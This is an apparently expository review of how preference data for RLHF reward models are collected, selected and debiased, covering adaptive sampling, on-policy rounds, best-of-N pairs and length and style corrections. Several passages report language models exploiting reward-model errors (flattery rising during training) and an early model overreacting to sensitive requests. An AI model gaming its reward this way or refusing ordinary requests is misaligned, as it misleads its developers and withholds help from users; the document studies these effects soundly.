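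Stability depends on the algorithm as well as on the options. UCB-1 always picks the option with the highest plausible value, which is the option's average so far plus a margin that shrinks as the option collects votes. If two options are equally good, the one with fewer votes has the wider margin, so the algorithm returns to it and the vote counts even out. *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* (2025) cites proofs that UCB-1 is stable under certain conditions, but shows that some algorithms with better worst-case performance, such as MOSS, are not. Thompson sampling can split its choices between tied options differently from run to run. *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) fixes this by making the algorithm more optimistic about its options, and *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (2026) adds a penalty to other bandit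 algorithms for the same purpose.

According to *Avoiding the Price of Adaptivity* (2025), an interval for a linear model with d features may have to be wider by a factor of order √(d log T) if it must be valid under every adaptive rule. A stable algorithm avoids this widening. *Efficient Inference after Directionally Stable Adaptive Experiments* (2026) finds that under a weaker condition, directional stability, the usual estimators are as precise as possible in large samples. But it assumes that the analyst's model of the outcomes is correct, and leaves the case of a wrong model to future work.

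These results give developers a reason to choose a stable algorithm before a study begins, but they are less useful to someone who is given data already collected by an algorithm of unknown stability. Hadad and colleagues warn that even algorithms that eventually settle may take a long time to do so, depending on the unknown gaps between options, and that few studies continue long after that point.

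Even with stability, an unweighted average can also mislead when the voters change. Suppose approval of both A and B is 40% in the first half of a study and 60% in the second, because different people have joined. If A gets half of the early votes and 90% of the late ones, its plain average is 53% and B's is 43%, although every group of users liked the two models equally. Weighting each vote by the inverse of its recorded assignment probability gives both models 50% on average. *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) develops intervals for this situation by treating the people who took part as given and relying only on the random assignment. The intervals are therefore for the average opinion of those participants, which may differ from that of next year's users.

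## The case for collecting judgments on the current model's outputs

Reweighting suits a fixed set of options, such as the models in a public ranking. A language model in training keeps changing, so judgments collected a few weeks ago may be about responses it no longer writes. Many developers therefore prefer on-policy data, meaning judgments of responses from the current model or a closely related one. They reason that a reward model needs to be accurate only for the responses it will score during training, so a thousand judgments of those are more useful than a thousand spread evenly over everything a model might write. *Preference Data*, Lambert's chapter in the RLHF textbook, calls the need for on-policy data an important assumption behind data collection, but adds that this need is not well documented.

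### Why judgments go out of date

Let r be the reward people would really give a response and r̂ the reward model's estimate of it. Training adjusts the language model π to maximise

E[r̂(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the responses y come from π, π₀ is the model before training, KL measures how far π has moved from π₀, and β sets the penalty for moving. The reward model's average error during training is E[r̂(x, y) − r(x, y)] over the same responses. A response that π never writes adds nothing to this error, however badly the reward model would score it.

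People judged responses from π₀, but training moves the model away from π₀. The π that maximises the objective multiplies each response's old probability by e^(r̂/β) and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose the old model opens 1% of its answers with flattery. People are indifferent to it, but the reward model was trained on few examples and scores these answers 2 points too high. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of flattery by e⁴, or about 55, and its share rises from 1% to 36%. The average error rises from 0.02 to 0.71 points, although the reward model hasn't changed. Statisticians call such a change in the mix of cases distribution shift.

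Fresh judgments would quickly expose the mistake, because about 360 of the next 1,000 responses, rather than 10, would contain flattery. Developers therefore work in rounds. In each round, they collect comparisons of the current model's outputs, train a reward model on them, and train the language model against the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) formally describes this process. Even then, the judgments lag behind the model, because they describe it as it was at the start of the round.

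### How developers have collected comparisons

OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. Most responses came from models trained to imitate human-written answers, and some came from models already trained against a reward model. Ranking four responses yields 6 comparisons and ranking nine yields 36, so OpenAI divided each prompt's loss by its number of comparisons to make every prompt count equally.

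Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) made rounds central to the method in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They built Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset in three stages. Crowdworkers chatted with the company's models, chose between two responses at every turn, and continued the conversation from the one they chose. In the first stage, they made 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness, using a model not yet trained with RLHF. In the second stage, the model usually generated 16 candidates for each response, and an early reward model selected the one to show. This added 52,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 2,000 for harmlessness. The third stage lasted about five weeks, with newly trained models introduced roughly weekly, and added 22,000 comparisons, all for helpfulness.

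Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) explains that a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on outputs from a new version of the language model. Meta therefore gathered judgments of the latest version's outputs before each new round of training, in weekly batches that totalled 1.4 million comparisons. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports six rounds of training. Meta trained each Llama 3 reward model on all the preference data available at the time, but used mainly the latest batches for direct preference optimisation, which needs no reward model.

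*Tulu 3* (2024), an open training recipe from the research institute Ai2, uses an AI judge. The developers had four models, drawn at random from a pool, respond to each prompt, and GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. They then averaged each response's ratings and paired the top response with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. For some prompts, one response came from the model they were about to train.

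NVIDIA has released datasets of human judgments for anyone to use, so the responses can't be on-policy for every user's model. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller predecessor of HelpSteer3-Preference.

| System or dataset | Source of prompts | Candidate responses | Judges | What the developers left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | OpenAI's users and contractors | Four to nine | About 40 contractors | Prompts with a very unclear task |
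| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | Two, from the same or different models | The same crowdworkers | The weakest preferences |
| Llama 2 | Annotators | Two, from different versions of the model, at varying temperatures | The same annotators | Choices of an unsafe response over a safe one |
| Llama 3 | Annotators | Two, from different models | The same annotators | Slight and marginal preferences |
| Tülu 3 | Existing and newly generated prompt collections | Four, from randomly drawn models | GPT-4o | Two of the four responses |
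| HelpSteer2-Preference | Mostly an archive of users' chats | Two, from the earlier HelpSteer2 dataset | Three to five annotators | Large disagreements and average scores near zero |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Two archives of users' chats | Two, from different models in a pool of 17 | Three to five annotators | Large disagreements and, for reward models, ties |

### What the published accounts leave out

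None of these developers' main accounts of data collection gives the probability that a particular pair reached a judge. Tülu 3 comes closest because it randomly selected both the models that answered and the lower-rated response that went into each pair. An outsider who knew the size of the model pool could work out how often each model took part. For HH-RLHF or Llama 2, the outsider would also need to know which versions were running each week and how often each answered.

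The main accounts of the human-judged datasets also don't report randomising which response came first. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators favoured the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. As with HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues can't tell whether stronger models or annotators' habits caused the imbalance. Random placement would have largely ruled out stronger models as the cause. The annotators also scored each response separately, and the second response scored higher for helpfulness in 39.3% of tasks and the first in 33.9%. These scores don't settle what caused the imbalance, because the same people saw both responses.

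For longer conversations in HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues replaced the assistant's earlier turns with text from their own 17 models. Annotators therefore saw follow-up messages that users had written in reply to different answers.

Most of these developers also discard judgments because of what the judge said. Suppose 40% of people strongly prefer response A and 20% slightly prefer it, while 10% strongly prefer B and 30% slightly prefer B. A's win rate is 60%, but it rises to 80% if the developer drops slight preferences, as Meta did for Llama 3. Weighting by selection probability can't undo this, because whether a vote is kept depends on the vote itself. For Llama 2, Meta removed comparisons in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, on the grounds that people would also prefer safer responses. The remaining data can't show how often people prefer the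 unsafe one.

Such filters may well give a reward model clearer examples, but they make the raters seem to agree more than they did. In HelpSteer2-Preference, agreement between annotators was 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.84 after Wang and colleagues removed outlying votes and tasks with large disagreements, and to 0.88 once they also removed tasks whose votes averaged near zero.

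Outsiders know less about how developers collect human judgments for their newest models. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect them, and nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, describes how Meta mixed its own comparisons with public datasets for Llama 2 and finds no related information in follow-up work.

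*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) describes two quite different ways of choosing responses, each from an open dataset that researchers still use. In PRISM, a conversation opens with responses from several of 21 models, and the winning model supplies all the responses in later turns. People who like a model's style therefore judge most of its later responses, so the later votes probably make it look better than it is. The other dataset, Community Alignment, samples four responses from a single Llama model in a way that makes them take different stances.

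### Does fresh data help?

In the best direct test, Bai and colleagues trained one model on 44,000 comparisons from the first stage of HH-RLHF and another, with the same settings, on about 15,000 from each of the three stages. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model. The two datasets were about the same size, so the gain did not come from having more data. But it may not have come from on-policy data alone, because the later stages also contained better responses, and Bai and colleagues think their crowdworkers probably improved during the project. One third of the winning mixture was old data, so the test supports adding fresh judgments to the old ones rather than replacing them.

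Bai and colleagues also looked at what happens without fresh data. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained language models against one reward model while scoring them with both. The scores agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, which suggests that the language model had begun to exploit that reward model's errors. The two reward models learned from similar data and may share some errors, so this method probably misses some of the exploitation.

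The Tülu 3 paper reports that, with the prompts held constant, adding pairs in which one response came from the Tülu model gave better average benchmark scores than using only other models' responses. This is cleaner evidence about the effect of the responses' source, but GPT-4o supplied the preferences, and benchmark scores measure something different from what people like.

Meta compared its helpfulness reward model with public ones on pairs of Llama 2 responses. Meta's model predicted the annotators' choices 63.2% of the time, compared with 52.8% and 53.8% for two public models, which is barely better than guessing. But Meta's model had also learned from Meta's annotators and instructions, so training on different responses explains only some of the gap.

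Other findings suggest that developers need not collect every judgment on the current model's outputs. Meta kept public comparisons of other models' outputs in its training data because they did no visible harm and might make the reward model harder to exploit. Almost all of Anthropic's comparisons were of outputs from models with 52 billion parameters, yet models more than fifty times smaller improved when trained against the resulting reward models.

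Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) note in *RLHF Workflow* that researchers widely report large gains from collecting data in rounds. Their open recipe replaces people with a preference model they trained on existing public datasets. That model can score new responses, but it can't supply new information about what people want, so if it overrates flattery, it will do so again in every round.

Fresh human judgments are also hard to arrange. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries. The early weeks go to calibration, and the buyer hopes to see a better model by week four or five. Suppliers schedule their annotators weeks ahead, so a buyer can't easily pause, and a team that falls behind may have to keep paying for judgments of a model it doesn't trust.

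### Pairing the best of several samples

A developer who wants on-policy pairs with a clear winner can use best-of-N sampling, in which the current model generates N responses and a judge picks the best. The developer then pairs that response with either the worst or a random one of the others. With N = 2, this is an ordinary comparison.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what a reward model learns from such pairs. They assume that the judge always follows some hidden reward. In the version that is easiest to analyse, the rejected response is a separate random draw from the same model. The reward that best fits the data is then

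r_N(x, y) = log[P_best(y | x) / P_base(y | x)] + c(x),

where P_base is the model's probability of writing the response, P_best is the probability that this response will be the best of N, and c(x) is a constant for each prompt. Let F be the share of the model's responses that rank no higher than y. Since P_best is the probability that all N samples rank no higher than y, minus the probability that they all rank lower, the formula becomes roughly (N − 1) log F plus a constant when any single response is rare.

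The learned reward therefore ranks responses correctly, but the gaps between their rewards depend on N and on the model that wrote the candidates. The table applies the approximation to one response that beats 90% of the model's outputs and another that beats 50%. The last column gives the share of pairs in which both responses come from the worse half of the model's outputs.

| N | Gap in learned reward | Implied chance that the better response wins | Pairs from the worse half |
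|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59 | 64% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 1.76 | 85% | 3.1% |
| 8 | 4.11 | 98% | 0.2% |
| 16 | 8.82 | Over 99.9% | 0.0008% |

The judge's opinion of the two responses is the same in every row. A developer who used the reward gap to measure how strongly people prefer one response would mostly be measuring N.

In practice, the rejected response comes from the same N samples as the chosen one, so the chosen one always outranks it. A fully flexible reward model could then keep lowering its loss by widening the gaps between scores, and no finite set of scores would minimize the loss. Pukdee and colleagues show that if the size of the rewards is limited, the result approaches that of the simpler version as N grows. The difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/(N − 1) when the rejected response is picked at random, and exponentially when it is the worst of the samples.

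A larger N makes the right order easier to learn, because it takes more estimation error to reverse a wide gap. But it also weakens the links between responses, as the last column of the table shows. When N is very large and the rejected response is chosen at random, the comparisons form a star, with the best response in the centre and every other response linked only to it. If the developer always rejects the worst response, only the link between best and worst remains. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with connectivity, which is based on how similar two reward models can look on the training comparisons while disagreeing on the comparisons that matter. When connectivity is close to zero, the developer can hardly tell the two models apart from the data. Connectivity is a version of the overlap condition, and in their analysis it can shrink exponentially as N grows.

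The best N therefore depends on the number of pairs. In a simulation with uniformly distributed responses, a larger N gave higher accuracy when there were few pairs. With 8,192 or more pairs, N = 2 did as well or better, and with 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points. Pukdee and colleagues then used UltraFeedback prompts, responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and an existing reward model as the judge. In this test, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. A small N never did better than a large one, perhaps because the test comparisons were less varied than in the simulation.

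Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when human labels are scarce, but their count of the labels seems too low. They say that finding the best of N responses takes at most log₂N comparisons, or four for N = 16. A knockout tournament with 16 entrants has four rounds, but it takes 15 matches. If people judged every match, the 2,048 pairs would require 30,720 judgments, compared with 8,192 for the larger dataset. A large N saves human effort only if people can pick the best of many responses at a glance, as they may be able to with images, or if software picks it for them.

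### Responses that the model doesn't write

If a model no longer produces some kind of response, judgments of its outputs give no evidence about how people would judge that kind. Supporters of on-policy collection can reply that such responses can't affect training either, since the reward model will never have to score them. This is true only while the responses stay absent, and it applies only to training. Developers who want to know what people value need judgments of the responses that people would have liked but never saw.

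Missing examples can also affect training, as they did with Anthropic's harmlessness data. Crowdworkers tried to provoke the model, chose the more harmful of its two responses and continued from there, so after the first turn the data contained few examples of a good reply to a bad request. Bai and colleagues found that early models trained on these data overreacted to anything sensitive, for example by recommending therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure. They wanted a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the person out of it, but the model couldn't learn how to do that from these comparisons. They recommend asking crowdworkers to choose the better response instead, which would help only if the model sometimes wrote the kind of reply they wanted.

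As a model improves, its outputs can provide fewer useful comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues find that a reward model separates two responses more easily when the sampled model often writes responses of intermediate quality. They tested this by changing how often responses of different quality appeared among the candidates. On a safety dataset, including more low-scoring responses increased the reward model's accuracy the most, while including more high-scoring ones substantially reduced it. A model that gets safer produces more of these high-scoring responses. The experiment measured only the reward model, so the effect on a language model trained with it is unknown.

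Skills can also fade when each version learns only from the last. Meta trained the third version of Llama 2 on the second version's best responses, as scored by a reward model, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. *Llama 2* reports that adding the best responses from all earlier versions fixed the problem, but gives no figures. These responses were examples to imitate rather than human judgments, but a reward model trained only on the latest comparisons could lose earlier skills in a similar way. This is a good reason to keep old judgments, as Anthropic did and Meta did for the Llama 3 reward models.

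Pooling the rounds makes causal conclusions harder to draw, because other things change along with the model. For Llama 3, Meta made the prompts more complex as the model improved, concentrating on areas where it was weak. A newer version could win fewer comparisons than an older one because it faced harder prompts. Running old and new versions side by side on the same prompts avoids this. Anthropic often ran several versions at once in its final stage, partly to compare them.

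### Bringing missing responses back

Anthropic's other reason for running several versions was that RLHF makes a model's outputs less varied. Supporters of on-policy collection generally suggest addressing the problem of missing responses by sampling from several models or raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more likely.

Raising the sampling temperature only partly helps to draw out replies the model rarely gives. At temperature T, the model raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so a probability of zero stays at zero. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of choosing a first word that leads to a religious reply. At a temperature of 1.3, the top of the range that Meta found best for drawing many samples from its RLHF-trained Llama 2, the chance is still only about 0.5%. At a temperature of 2 it is about 3%, but other unlikely words also become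 more likely, including wrong ones.

Adding a second model can help more. If it gives the religious reply 20% of the time and supplies half of the responses, about 10% of all responses will be of this kind. But this works only if the second model gives replies that the first rarely gives. The 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested often failed to offer traditional values even when several responses were available, so adding more models like them would probably have helped little. Asking one model for different stances, as in Community Alignment, is a more direct way to get the missing views. People can also write the missing responses themselves. Llama 3's annotators could edit the response they had chosen, and Meta ranked the edited version above both originals.

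In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) trained language models to write pairs of responses on which preference models disagree. They first trained five preference models on separate parts of UltraFeedback, using an AI judge's preferences. Their average prediction matched the judge in 92% of the comparisons on which the five models agreed most, and in 59% of those on which they agreed least. Formenti and colleagues then trained one language model to write responses and another to write alternatives that would make the five models disagree about which response was better. The share of pairs with high disagreement rose from 10% to 34%.

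This makes it cheaper to generate contentious pairs, but human labels are usually the larger expense. The five models' average prediction was wrong for 30% of the contentious pairs from the trained language models and 34% of all pairs from the same language models before training. A developer would have found slightly more errors per label by asking people about the pairs generated before training.

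A modest amount of outside sampling costs little. Suppose a developer has 1,000 responses to collect and takes 100 from the second model in the example above. About 20 of those will be religious replies, where the current model alone would have produced one. The standard error of an average over the current model's outputs rises by only about 5%, because 900 responses still come from that model. If the developer records which model wrote each response and at what temperature, the probability of a response is

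P(y | x) = Σ w_m P_m(y | x),

where w_m is the share of responses from source m and P_m is that source's probability of writing y. The second model then does the same job as an exploration floor, and inverse probability weighting can restore the mix of responses that the current model would have written.

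## The case for correcting bias after collection

Many developers can't choose what raters see, because they train on comparisons that other people collected for other purposes. The collection behind *RLHF Workflow*, for example, pools about 700,000 comparisons from eight public datasets, each with its own prompts, models and judges. Supporters of correction expect most preference data to keep coming from sources like these, so they would remove the bias afterwards, either from the data or from the reward model.

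Most of this research concerns length and formatting. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reports that the longer response wins 56% to 63% of the time in open preference datasets, and that reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and reward. The usual remedy in industry is to collect more comparisons and discard those that show the bias. One team selected 26 million of 40 million comparisons, which few developers could afford to do.

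### What the votes leave open

If longer responses win 60% of the time, raters may like length, or longer responses may contain more of what they want. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, show that votes can fail to distinguish these explanations. Suppose a response wins with probability

σ(aS + bA),

where S is its lead in quality, A is its lead in length, and a and b are how much raters care about each. If the two leads are always equal, the probability becomes σ((a + b)S). Raters who care only about quality (a = 1, b = 0) and raters who care only about length (a = 0, b = 1) then vote identically, and more votes won't help. Real data have a weaker correlation, so the votes contain some information about the difference. Anyone who corrects the data has to supply the rest as an assumption.

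### Recombining responses across prompts

Liu and colleagues assume that a quality should count only if it depends on the prompt. They call everything else an artifact, including length, bold type and stock openings such as "Sure, here is the response". Their method creates comparisons in which artifacts don't help:

1. Shuffle the dataset twice, so that each prompt comes with its own two responses and four responses to other prompts.
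2. Pair each of the prompt's own responses with each of the other four, and record the prompt's own response as the winner. This adds eight comparisons.
3. Pair the other four with one another and record ties. This adds six.
4. Train an ordinary reward model on the original data and run it on half of the new comparisons. Keep those where its predicted probability is off by at least 0.2.
5. Train a new reward model on the original and remaining comparisons, about 2.4 million in all.

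In step 2, the winners and the losers each contain equal numbers of responses that won and lost their original comparisons, so neither group is longer on average. If the longer response wins 60% of the original comparisons and 50% of the eight new ones, its overall win rate before filtering is 51%.

The method raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on difficult chat questions but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. A chatbot trained with the new reward model wrote answers averaging 1,723 characters instead of 2,416. The size of its improvement against GPT-4 depends largely on whether length should count. Its win rate rose from 41.1% to 43.3%, while its length-controlled win rate, a statistical estimate of how often it would win if lengths were equal, rose from 33.5% to 52.5%.

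The new labels depend on the assumption that even a losing response is an acceptable answer to its own prompt, which is usually reasonable. A bigger limitation is that they only train the reward model to favour relevant answers over irrelevant ones, so they provide no evidence about why raters chose the longer of two relevant answers. If people want plain language whatever the question, this method will also treat that preference as an artifact and weaken it in the reward model.

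### Rewriting responses at a different length

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) object that recombining responses never changes length while holding content fixed. They sampled 50,000 comparisons in which the longer response had won and used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, to rewrite the responses in two ways. Some rewrites changed the length but kept the meaning, for instance by adding or cutting filler, while others made the content worse at the same length. They used a classifier to check whether the meaning had stayed the same.

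Suppose a long response A beats a short response B. Kim and colleagues shorten A to about the length of B and have a reward model score the two again. If B now scores higher, they infer that A won because of its length. They counted a comparison as biased if more than half of its rewrites reversed the result, and 47% of comparisons met this threshold. They then trained reward models on pairs in which B beats the shortened A, and on pairs in which A beats a worse response of the same length.

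This works only if content and length are separable, the rewriter can change one without the other, and any preference between responses of equal length reflects content. The third assumption is the most doubtful because the preferences come from a 3-billion-parameter reward model. Kim and colleagues removed the original labels, so when this model misjudges a shortened response, its mistake becomes training data. A beginner may also have needed the longer explanation.

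Kim and colleagues tested the corrected reward model on Chatbot Arena votes in which people had preferred a much shorter response. The original model scored the preferred response higher in only 24.9% of these comparisons, and the corrected one did so in 49.3%. The corrected model no longer usually favored the longer response, but it did no better than guessing. It was still more useful for training. A chatbot trained with it wrote answers 45% shorter than one trained with the original, and its win rate against a Llama 2 model was 32.6% instead of 28.5%.

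### Reweighting the training pairs

Wang and colleagues keep the existing comparisons and change how much each one counts. They start from RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents correct and incorrect answers in plain and elaborate styles. On the easy questions, the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and on the hard questions, the incorrect one does. A reward model trained in the usual way scored 87.6% on the easy questions and 42.4% on the hard ones.

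The next step is to find out which training pairs cause the gap. Retraining the model once for each of its 74,508 pairs would cost far too much. Wang and colleagues instead sample many slightly different versions of the trained model and record each version's loss on every training pair and on the benchmark. They define the susceptibility of a benchmark loss φ to a training pair with loss ℓ as

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L),

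where L is the average training loss. If the versions that fit a pair unusually well do unusually badly on the hard questions, χ is positive, and giving that pair more weight should make the hard questions harder still. The researchers specify the changes they want, here a higher loss on easy questions and a lower loss on hard ones. They calculate the smallest reweighting that should produce these changes, scale it up or down by trial and error, and retrain the model.

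Unlike inverse probability weights, which depend on how a pair was selected, these weights depend on the result the developer wants. The method therefore assumes that the benchmark defines bias correctly. It also relies on an approximation that holds for small changes in weight, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their changes are large. Nearly 4,000 comparisons, about 5% of the total, received negative weights, so the researchers swapped the winner and loser in each.

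Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on the hard questions and fell by 14.0 on the easy ones. Where the two answers had the same style, accuracy fell from 70.6% to 69.1%. As in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the reward model relied less on style without getting better at judging content.

The reweighting also reduced accuracy on easy safety questions that deserve an answer, from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a short refusal had lost to an answer at least twice as long. Because these pairs resemble length bias, the method had reduced their average weight to 0.27. Restoring their weights to 1 recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy. Being able to trace a fault to particular comparisons is an advantage, but a developer whose benchmark lacked these safety questions might never have noticed the fault.

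Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours of computing on high-end GPUs. Developers can reuse the weights for related models. Weights from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model raised accuracy on hard questions by 16.0 points in the 2-billion version and 13.6 points in the 27-billion version, but by only 2.8 points in a Llama model.

### Rewriting twice to measure a reward model's bias

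Before correcting a reward model, a developer should know how much a response's length affects its score. Comparing average scores for long and short responses doesn't measure this, because long and short responses differ in other ways. Comparing each response with a version that a language model has rewritten to a different length can also mislead, because language models tidy up the text they rewrite.

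In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) use film reviews to demonstrate the problem. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite these to begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, and one review's reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, as if the reward model penalized opening vowels. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the reward stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, which is zero.

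To see why this works, let a response's reward be r(W) + e, where W is 1 if it has the feature and 0 if not, and e is the contribution of anything the rewriter changes by accident. The difference between the two rewrites is

r(1) − r(0) + (e₁ − e₀).

If the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they affect the reward equally with and without the feature, e₁ and e₀ have the same average and cancel out over many responses. As the researchers added more typos in the experiment, the estimate from double rewriting stayed near zero, while the other two estimates moved further from zero. On real reward models, the simple comparison of averages gave much larger effects of length than double rewriting did, so Reber and colleagues suspect that much of the apparent length bias comes from poor measurement.

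For length, the accidental changes seem more likely to depend on the direction of the rewrite. A rewriter may add a useful example whenever it lengthens an answer and delete one whenever it shortens one. These changes don't cancel, so the estimated effect of length would include the effect of the example.

### Comparing reward models with people

People may care about length too, so even a perfect measurement of a reward model's response to length can't show whether that response is excessive. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore had people and models judge the same rewritten pairs. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to strengthen the feature, then rewrote it again to remove the feature. Three people judged each pair of rewrites,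 and the majority decided. Crowdworkers judged the pairs for four of the features, and the researchers judged those for vagueness because the questions were technical.

People chose the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, while four reward models scored it higher in 60.1% on average. For jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. The reward models chose lists in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose them about as often. The reward models chose flattery slightly less often than people did, but chatbots acting as judges chose it in about 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

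Reward models and people can have similar averages and still disagree about individual pairs. On flattery, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people in 40.6% of pairs. Some of this disagreement is noise in the human verdicts. For length, the published agreement rate implies that the three judges were unanimous in only about 16% of the pairs with a majority. With about 90 usable pairs per feature, the human percentages also have a margin of error of up to 10 points, which is much smaller than the gaps for length and jargon.

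In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one response used jargon, that response won 54.4% of the time. People chose jargon far less often when the rewrites isolated it, perhaps because in ordinary data it accompanies expertise, which they do want. But the rewrites may also have used more extreme jargon. One replaced a remark about healthy blood pressure with a phrase about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Bharadwaj and colleagues add that a feature is easier to notice when little else differs between two answers. The result for lists needs more caution, because the published instruction for removing lists is actually an instruction to remove flattery, which may be a copying error in the appendix.

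Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models. They took training comparisons in which neither response had the feature, added the feature to the losing response, and trained the models to keep ranking that response lower. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Feature | How often reward models favour it | Disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
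|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The correction clearly helped with vagueness and jargon. It probably overcorrected for flattery and lists, since the reward models hadn't favoured either more often than people did. A developer without the human judgments could not have known which features needed correcting.

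### Showing the rewrites to people

If a dataset contains no long, inaccurate answers, reweighting it can't show how people would judge one. Recombining responses only pairs the same answers differently. Rewriting can produce the missing answer, but in the training methods above, a rule or a model then determines whether it is labeled as preferred. Changing the reward model's architecture doesn't help either. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found that adversarial training failed on combinations missing from their data.

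Supporters of correction can reply that a developer can also show the rewritten pairs to people, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. If the developer assigns the pairs at random, the correction becomes a new randomised experiment that breaks the correlation between length and content, much as a good design would have done before collection.

Random assignment alone doesn't isolate the effect of length, because an experimenter can randomise only whole texts. If the longer versions are also friendlier, the experiment measures the combined effect of length and friendliness. Fong and Grimmer (2023), in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, therefore assume that no unmeasured feature both affects readers and varies with the feature being studied.

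Using a single text for each condition also requires assuming that the feature has the same effect whatever else the text contains. Fong and Grimmer reviewed 51 political science articles with text-based experiments. Of the 29 survey experiments, 97% used a single text per condition, and in about two thirds another feature could have confounded the result. They recommend writing many versions for each condition, then measuring and adjusting for other differences between them. A developer could lengthen some answers with repetition, others with examples and others with caveats. If people dislike the repetition but like the examples, a single correction for length would be wrong for both.

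*Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, by Imai and Nakamura, adds a condition called separability. Researchers must be able to change the feature without changing anything else that affects the response, and the other features must not determine whether it is present. Length and the number of facts can satisfy this, since a writer can pad a short list of facts. Jargon and readability probably can't, because unfamiliar terms make a text harder for lay people to read. An experiment could measure the combined effect of jargon and readability but couldn't separate their individual effects.

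When separability holds, Imai and Nakamura use the language model's own internal representation of each text to adjust for accidental differences. They first train a network to compress this representation into a short summary that predicts people's responses, then use the summary to estimate how likely each text was to have the feature. Learning the summary first helps avoid the loss of overlap that comes from adjusting for a full embedding. Estimated probabilities close to 0 or 1 suggest that overlap has failed anyway. The method needs an open model that always writes the same text from the same prompt. In simulations with candidate biographies, it had smaller errors than earlier methods, and its confidence intervals contained the true effect about as often as they should.

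Developers could also make the feature less conspicuous to raters by randomly choosing the long or short version of an answer and comparing it with another model's answer, instead of showing both versions side by side. The difference between the two versions' win rates would show how much length matters in an ordinary comparison. This takes more votes because the other model's answer adds variation. With 1,000 votes on each version and win rates near 50%, the margin of error for the difference would be about 4.4 percentage points.

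## Whether selection can be ignored when the preference model is wrong

Many analysts fit a reward model without correcting for how the pairs were chosen. A well-known theorem justifies this if the choice depended only on recorded data and the preference model is right. Much of the disagreement between people who favour active sampling and people who favour randomising or reweighting is therefore about whether the preference model is right.

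### Why the selection probabilities drop out

Let H_t be everything on record before vote t, including earlier votes and the current prompt. The probability of the whole dataset is a product over votes,

L(s) = ∏ π_t(pair_t | H_t) × P(vote_t | pair_t, s),

where π_t is the selection probability and s stands for the scores. The selection probabilities don't contain s, so they multiply the likelihood of every possible set of scores by the same number. The scores that make the data most probable are the same with or without them, and the analyst doesn't even need to know them.

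*Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) gives the general conditions for ignoring selection. Votes that nobody cast are missing data, and they are missing at random if, given the recorded data, the probability of this pattern of missing votes doesn't depend on what those votes would have been. An algorithm that selects comparisons using only recorded votes and prompts meets this condition. The condition would fail if a site showed A against C mainly to programmers, who prefer C, and left people's occupations out of the data. Rubin also requires the parameters of the selection process to be distinct from the scores, which roughly means that an analyst would learn nothing about the scores from knowing the selection rule. Selection that meets both conditions is called ignorable, and an analyst who uses Bayesian methods or compares likelihoods can leave it out.

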